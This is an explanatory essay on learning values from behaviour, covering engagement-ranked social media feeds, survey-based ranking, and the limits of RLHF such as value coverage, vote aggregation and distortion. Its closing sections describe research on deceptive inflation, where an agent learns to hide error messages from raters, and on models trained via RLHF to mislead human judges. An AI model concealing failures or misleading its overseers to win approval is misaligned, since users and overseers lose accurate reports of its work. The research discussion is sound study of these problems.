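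When an agent sometimes follows a person's preferences and otherwise follows another set, an analyst who sees only the agent's choices can usually recover both sets and measure how far apart they are, provided there are at least four options. But the analyst can't tell which set is the person's. An agent that follows the person's preferences three-quarters of the time looks the same as one that follows them a quarter of the time, with the two sets swapped.

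If the agent's choices match the person's exactly, the agent may share the person's preferences or merely comply with them. Suleymanov notes that an agent with very different preferences could do a lot of harm if it later became slightly less compliant.

An agent can make odd choices even if its preferences match the person's. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an agent that may misread the menu. If an agent with exactly the person's preferences sometimes overlooked option A, the ratio in which it picked A and B would also change when C was removed. Suleymanov lists conditions that the data must satisfy if the mixture model is right. Checking these conditions would probably reveal some cases of misreading, but perhaps not all.

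### Values that one scale may not fit

All these methods assume that a reward function can represent what people value. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a preference for one option over another leaves out much of what a value means, such as whether the person thought the option kind, fair or honest, and that people may hold values that can't be measured on a common scale.

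Suppose a group of people can't decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick father, and half of them go. If the employer had offered $5,000 more, still only half would have gone. Under the exponential rule, an observer would have to conclude that these people place no value on $5,000 or that they are choosing almost at random. Yet any of them might take the better-paid of two similar jobs abroad without hesitation. They may value the money but not think it can settle whether to leave their father.

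An AI system has to act, so it needs some way to weigh one value against another, but a single reward function isn't the only way to do this. The system could keep a set of reward functions that weigh the values differently, act when one action is best under all of them, and ask the person otherwise. This would also be a sensible response to partial identifiability, since the set could include every reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

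This reply deals fairly well with values that people can't put on one scale, but it doesn't settle which preferences an AI system ought to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a pupil's essay just because the pupil would choose that every time. Developers could build such a rule into a reward function, but they couldn't learn it from the pupil's choices.

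## Social media feeds trained on clicks

Unlike a good tutor, social media companies mostly give people more of what they choose. They measure those choices by engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and use it in ranking the posts that billions of people see.

### How a feed ranks posts

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a platform typically removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user and then ranks them. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they want to keep people entertained. But that goal is too vague to rank posts by, so they use predicted engagement instead.

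In April 2023 Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. These included retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In simplified form,

score of a post = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted chance that the user takes it).

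The weights on predicted replies and likes strongly affect which posts rank first. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, while an insulting political post has a 1 percent chance of each. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127 and the political post scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so the political post ranks first.

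This is reward inference in a broad sense, because the score represents what the user wants and the company estimates it from behaviour, as developers do when they fit a chatbot's reward model to people's choices between answers. It is cruder than inverse reinforcement learning, because a feed's engineers train a model to predict what the user will do next and then decide how much each action counts. A weight of 27 on replies rests on the assumption that people reply to posts they are glad to have seen. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, and no one can test it with data on replies alone.

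### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user had chosen to follow. The second set shows roughly what the user would see without the ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

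The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier, expressed more hostility towards the other political side, and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

Some people may want more arguments than the accounts they follow usually provide, so showing them angrier tweets isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers asked participants whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on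 the site with the ranked feed, so longer use did not mean they wanted the political tweets they got. The audit gives much less reason to distrust engagement for tweets in general.

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative feed, in which they re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answers to that question and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than those Twitter chose. They were also less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers felt no better about their opponents.

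When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. But the researchers based this rule on their own view of what is good for public debate, not on anything users had said they wanted. The simulation also had very few tweets, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them for engagement. With more tweets to choose from, a real feed might include civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

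A feed may also change the people whose preferences a company is trying to measure. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. A company that keeps learning from its users' behaviour is then partly measuring the effects of its own ranking.

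### When a reply means disapproval

To compare feeds with users' deeper values, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then correlated the two, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' stated values, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values, at −0.15.

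The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs (−0.07). Someone who replies in order to argue has shown disapproval, and a ranking that counts her reply in the post's favour treats it as approval. The ranking then shows her more such posts, which she may also argue with.

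This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had only 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. If replies were as common among these as in their data overall (6.8 percent), there were about 65. They also say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

### A user who keeps scrolling

Clicks can be a poor guide to what users want even when nobody is angry. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

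Their model splits a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and measures welfare by the reflective side's preferences. Each item in the feed is worth v to her while she is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a chance p of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

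items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when she can't stop. Her reflective side knows roughly how visits turn out, and she doesn't open the app if her expected welfare is negative. The table shows examples with v set to 1.3.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
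|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| Slightly too moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |

Two of these feeds keep her for 13 items. One is the best feed in the table for her, and the other is no better for her than not having the app. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell them apart, even if it cares only about her welfare. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises steadily until she suddenly quits.

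Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping items may also be better ones. Suppose v = 1.3 + 0.4 × p. Her welfare then peaks at 4 points, when p is 0.5 and she views 11 items. A company that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.87, where she views 16 or 17 items and her welfare is back to zero.

The model gives companies reason to trust some behaviour more than other behaviour. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a person who keeps coming back presumably expects to be at least as well off with it as without it. But how well off she would be without it may depend on whether her friends still use it.

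### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports a sample of more than 1,000. The economists asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They later drew a sum at random, and a student could receive that offer only if her earlier answer implied that she would accept it. A student who named too high a figure could therefore miss an offer she wanted.

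They then asked the student for the same figure, supposing that the other participants at her university would also be offered the chance to leave. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants there, including herself, leave at once. The table gives the average value of four weeks' access. A negative figure means that students would pay to be rid of the platform.

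| What the student would keep | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account, while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Her own account, while others also get offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform for everyone (current users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform for everyone (nonusers' answers included) | −$43 | −$9 |

The first and third rows don't contradict each other. Let U(in, in) be a student's wellbeing when she and her classmates all use TikTok, U(out, in) when only her classmates do, and U(out, out) when nobody does. The averages for current users are

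U(in, in) − U(out, in) = $55

U(in, in) − U(out, out) = −$24.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U(out, out) − U(out, in) = $79. Being off TikTok for four weeks is worth $79 more to the average user if her classmates are off it too. Many students said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying on a platform they wished would go away.

Only the first line affects whether she keeps her account. Suppose her classmates' use of TikTok made her another $100 worse off whether or not she used it herself. Both terms in that line would fall by $100, and she would still want $55 to leave. The harm cancels out, just as the oiled coastline cancelled out of a shopper's choices. A choice that someone makes while other people's choices stay fixed can't show how she would value a change in everyone's choices. A man who stands up at a concert because the row in front is standing may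 still prefer that everyone sit. Most of a company's own experiments have the same limit if they change the feed for randomly chosen users and leave their friends' feeds alone.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Among current users, 60 percent put a negative value on having TikTok on campus, but only 46 percent did so for Instagram, so Instagram's average of −$6 must come from a minority who disliked it strongly. Even for TikTok, only 33 percent of users said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the others may have wanted to take a month off the app along with their friends, not lose it permanently. The figures come only from college students, who use these platforms heavily and live close to many of the people they follow. As a check, the economists asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5 percent wanted a world without it.

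### Why companies still rely on behaviour

Surveys can't easily replace clicks, because few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-question survey that engineers at the Chinese company Kuaishou added to a short-video app. The app showed the survey on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users clicked on fewer than 2 percent of the surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view produces a viewing time.

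Behaviour also contains information about satisfaction. People in the Kuaishou survey engaged more than their own average with videos they marked as satisfying, and less with those they marked as unsatisfying. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) offers similar evidence. When the company's old rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent, and its inputs included the ranking system's existing predictions of engagement. Part of the problem was evidently how the company had interpreted those predictions.

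People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed some of them and raised details they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview and 29 percent preferred the one based on their first description. Others got similar guidance but rewrote their descriptions themselves, and they were almost evenly split between the feed based on their first description and the one based on their rewrite.

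Even a clear statement may describe an ideal that the person wouldn't endorse after thinking about it. A nurse coming off a night shift might say she wants science documentaries and still be right to watch videos of dogs on skateboards. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) shows how easily a researcher can mistake such a difference for a conflict. Young adults scrolled through a feed for a minute, then divided ten coins among the posts to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news and gave it one coin or none. But someone who gave it one coin was asking for some of it, and a single click may have been all they wanted.

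More time on an app isn't always a bad sign. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a field experiment in which YouTube users were more satisfied with a focused mode than with one built around recommendations, and said it fitted their goals better. They also spent somewhat longer in the focused mode, a median of 145 minutes against 117. They were happiest when they could switch between the two.

### Feeds that use survey answers

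Companies have recently tested rankings that take survey answers into account. In Li and colleagues' seven-day trial, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9 percent, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 to 1.1 percent, and people watched for about 0.5 percent longer. In a Meta trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.8 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

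These trials show that a company can please users a little more without losing their attention. They are less informative about cases where pleasing users would mean losing some of it, because both companies added survey answers to rankings that still depended mainly on engagement. A larger change can reduce the time people spend on a platform. *Bonsai* (2025), which presents a tool for building feeds from users' written goals, notes that when Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

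In a longer academic trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ranked posts by their expected effect on society rather than by what users said they wanted. They used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Among 9,386 participants, five alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. Participants spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X. But they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a feed that is better for society may not be the one its users would ask for.

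A company that wants to use stated preferences also has to decide which question to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large platform. "Was this video worth your time?" is the closest to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by welfare, but the answers didn't improve predictions of whether someone would come back the next day, which were 78 percent accurate with or without them. Asking how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised accuracy to 83 percent, and the researchers built that question into the ranking. In a 14-day trial, clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percent and visits per user rose by 0.03 percent.

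Fewer unwanted videos are a benefit, but the researchers chose the question because it predicts return visits, which are another form of engagement. A student who wishes TikTok would disappear from her campus could still truthfully answer "very likely", because her friends will be on it tomorrow.

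## What human comparisons of AI answers record

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask raters which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to the choices. This question is more direct than asking people whether they expect to come back, and raters don't have to keep up with friends or resist an endless feed. The reward model can still miss something raters value if the two answers don't differ in it, if raters disagree about it, or if they can't see what the AI did.

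### What the conversations are about

One way to look for missing values is to count how often they come up. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) listed seven kinds of human value, drawing on philosophy and related journals. Five researchers then read 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which each conversation ends with two possible replies, one of which a rater chose. The researchers gave each example one label, choosing information seeking for 37 percent, wisdom or knowledge for 31 percent, and justice and human or animal rights for only 3 percent.

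They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84 percent correct. The table shows the shares for three of the seven values.

| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen replies | HH-RLHF, rejected replies | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
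| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The first two columns are almost identical, probably because both replies belong to the same conversation and the label mostly reflects what the user asked. In one example labelled as justice, the user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so these shares contain little information about what raters preferred. They don't show that raters cared little about justice, because a question such as where to get a flu vaccine gives raters no reason to think about it.

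The counts are more useful as a warning that a dataset may contain too few examples about rights. Obi and colleagues argue that such small shares make it virtually impossible to capture the range of people's preferences about rights. Their argument is convincing for WebGPT Comparisons, where 0.04 percent is about eight examples. In HH-RLHF, 1.76 percent is about 3,000 conversations, which could be plenty if the two replies in each conversation differed in how they treated people's rights.

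### What differs between two answers

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates a dataset's measurable preferences, which concern features that vary between the two answers being compared, from its expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the rater's choice. If both answers to every request are secular, for example, nobody can tell from the data whether raters would have liked a religious one.

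The study covered seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Its method turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features, and a language model puts the features into words, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length. Predictions based on these features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a full reward model did, so the features miss a fair amount of what drives raters' choices.

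What a dataset can measure depends heavily on where its answers come from. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at once, with instructions to make their values diverse. Those answers differed more in substance, for instance in whether they raised social justice.

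The Community Alignment researchers had found that ordinary answers were too alike to reflect the range of people's preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers selected to represent different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

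The researchers then checked how often a set of four answers contained at least one with traditional values. With the usual method, which samples each answer separately, an average of 15 percent of sets did. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the average to 60 percent. Models trained on the more varied sets also became better at learning preferences for both traditional and secular answers. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge classified the answers, and it was 80 to 91 percent accurate on answers whose values the researchers knew.

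More varied answers can cause a different error. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain this, since 75 percent of the raters placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. The model may have added it because the researchers had asked for diverse values. A reward model with no good measure of relevance could then give sustainability a negative weight even if raters liked it. It could penalise candour in the same way if the candid answers were also badly written.

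A low or negative weight is therefore good evidence that raters lack a value only if the requests made the value relevant and the answers differed in little else. For example, when someone asks how to heat a house cheaply, raters could compare two equally clear answers, one of which also mentions emissions. If they chose each answer half the time, they probably cared little about emissions in that setting. Developers also need to check the reward model, since it may not learn everything in the comparisons. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues propose measures of how well reward models capture the values developers want.

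### Sixty people against forty

Even when the answers differ in the right ways, the people comparing them may disagree. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and 40 percent prefer B by 5 units. On average, A is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

units more than B, so B is better by 1.4. But if all users pick the answer they like more, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and the reward model gives it the higher score. Nothing would change if the minority preferred B by 50 units.

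In a market, by contrast, if a unit were worth a dollar, every 100 users in this group would pay $200 in total for B and $60 for A. People can show how strongly they feel by how much they pay, although this also gives richer people more influence. Comparing two chatbot answers is free, so each choice counts as one vote.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if raters compare random pairs of answers and there is unlimited data, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, which is also a voting system. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

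The Borda count tends to favour compromises. Suppose 55 percent of users rank three answers A, C, B, and 45 percent rank them C, B, A. Answer A beats each of the others 55 percent of the time. Answer C beats A only 45 percent of the time but always beats B, so its average win rate is 72.5 percent and it gets the highest reward, even though most users prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can sound like a "safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Users who want A to win could rank C last, even though they prefer it to B.

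Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is a small nuisance to them and extremely useful to the minority who need it, but a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons learns to leave it out. Recruiting a wider range of raters would help if low-income students were missing from the panel, but not if they were already on it and outnumbered.

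The target here is average value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* does not defend this target, but other work does. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities if individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare one person's units of utility with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

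### What noisy choices add

Real raters aren't perfectly consistent, and how often they choose against their preference can show how strong it is. Under the exponential choice rule, someone who slightly prefers A will still often pick B, but will rarely do so if the preference is strong. The table applies the rule to the 60–40 example. A higher β means that choices follow values more closely.

| β | How often the 60 percent pick A | How often the 40 percent pick B | A's share of all comparisons |
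|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | almost 100% | 60% |

B wins whenever β is below about 1.6. At a β of 1, the people who prefer A choose B often enough for the minority to win. At a β of 5, almost everyone votes for their favourite, and the votes contain almost no information about how strongly people prefer it.

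This works only if people's errors depend on how much they care, and in the same way for everyone. If the 60 percent answered carefully (β = 5) and the 40 percent hurried (β = 0.2), A would win 70 percent of the comparisons. Comparisons alone can't confirm that everyone has the same β, because a stronger preference and a higher β have the same effect on choices.

Even if the assumption holds, some of the information is lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the loss by

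distortion = best possible average value ÷ average value that people get,

taking the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the value they might have had.

Suppose 20 percent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With a β of 5, A wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

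of its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs, so A doesn't stand out in the data. Yet A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08. A developer who picks one of the others gives users less than half of what they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

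When the trained model may give any answer, the distortion of RLHF is higher than this figure but at most its square. The table shows both figures, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, the losses from RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may rank A and B in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the trained model from giving C very often, so the outcome depends on how the reward model ranks A and B.

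This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model would give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies that mismatch for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". One of the researchers, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original study. The exponential losses are therefore best read as a warning about which answers developers ask people to compare, rather than a forecast for ordinary chatbots.

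Developers could learn more by asking the same person to compare the same answers many times. They could then use the choice rule to infer that person's values up to a constant. But in RLHF, developers usually pool comparisons without tracking who made them.

### Training that allows for disagreement

Rawat describes RLHF as an economics problem, in which developers have to elicit preferences, combine them and give people reasons to answer truthfully. Several methods combine preferences in different ways.

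Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even with a limit on how far the model may drift. But it can't recover information that raters never gave, so it would still pick A in the 60–40 example with near-certain choices.

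Siththaranjan and colleagues instead had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, wider where raters disagree. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful reply in some conversations and the less harmful reply in others. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction the rater had followed. They then scored answers to jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of the jailbreaks.

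When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, that figure fell to 13 percent with one version of the method and 20 percent with another. The reward models still judged which of two harmless answers was more helpful almost as well as before. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people who disagree on moral questions. Using the low end also gives a lot of power to whoever objects most, which is reasonable when an answer could help someone make a bomb but less reasonable when it is a joke.

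A chatbot can give different answers to different groups of users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for doing this using what a company already knows about its users, such as their settings. The groups can overlap, and each person needs to make only one comparison. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method can serve a group almost perfectly if its members mostly share a favourite, but if group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than before.

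Tailored answers may also tell people only what they already believe. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising low-risk features, such as layout. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

### What raters can't see

Raters can agree completely and still reward the wrong behaviour if they don't know what the AI did. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, much of the work is hidden from raters, so they judge what they believe happened. Similarly, residents who don't know how polluted their air is bid on homes based on what they believe about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this problem to the standard model of RLHF. The rater sees a record of the AI's work, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses based on the value she expects. Training on her choices then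 favours behaviour that looks good in the record.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose half of its attempts fail. A successful installation is worth 6 points. A failure is worth -4 if the user sees the error and -6 if the agent hides it, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, or that it hid an error.

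| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 1.5 |

The rater sees an empty log as a loss of 3 points, which is better than a visible error. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although users would be better off seeing them. Training would favor showing errors only if the rater believed that more than two-thirds of empty logs meant a hidden error.

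Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent scores better by making raters overestimate its work, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did well. For example, if raters assume that a short log means the agent did nothing, it might fill the log with pages of detail that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues proved that when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't actually the best, training produces at least one of these problems, provided that the same events always produce the same record.

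Developers could try to correct for what raters believe. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because more than one reward function still fitted the rater's choices. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, developers can infer only the average value of the two cases from the rater's choices.

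*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea in theory. If a rater praises a robot because she thinks it grasped a ball, developers should treat her praise as approval of grasping the ball, not of whatever the robot actually did. The paper acknowledges that nobody can specify people's beliefs precisely. *RLHS* (2025) avoids some of the guesswork by simulating what happens after the user takes the AI's advice and collecting feedback once the outcome is visible. Models trained this way served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback, but the method depends on how realistic the simulated outcomes are.

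### Persuasive but wrong answers

An experiment with human judges seemed to show the same problem in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct. After the models were trained, people approved their work more often, although it was hardly more accurate, and accepted more of the wrong answers.

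A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story. When the critics corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead people.

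The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But it fits Lang and colleagues' theory, since a reward model that has no access to the story is an extreme case of limited visibility.

More careful review can reduce this problem. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' story task came from several people working without a time limit, which is too expensive for most training data. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few costly reviews of everything the AI did with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the AI about its work. Raters can also make up for missing information with help from other sources. The critics point out that judges in an earlier study of AI debates couldn't read the whole story either, but had other ways to test an argument. Experts are most useful for questions of fact. A programmer can tell whether code runs,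 but she can't use her training to settle how much a chatbot should care about animals.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers using written principles, and developers train on its judgements. Principles usually supplement human comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading laboratories use RLHF and that Anthropic's researchers continued to explore it alongside Constitutional AI.

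A written principle is closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one, so it can cover values that comparisons don't capture. A developer can tell a model to respect people's rights even if no rater ever compared two answers that differed in this way, just as economists can survey people about a coastline whose value to them doesn't affect what they buy.

Principles can also protect people who don't take part in the comparisons. On LMArena, a website where people submit requests and vote on the answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for toxic material. The voter is the person who made the request, so anyone else the answer might harm has no vote. Movva and colleagues deliberately put a principle ahead of the voters' choices by reversing the votes in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases, then trained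 a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer.

Raters also often work from written instructions, as they did for HH-RLHF. Their choices then partly record how well they applied the instructions, so a developer who treats those choices as the raters' own values is partly measuring what the company asked for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to summarise existing comparisons as a list of principles that people can read and criticise. The list can reveal unintended biases, but it can't include a value that didn't affect the choices.

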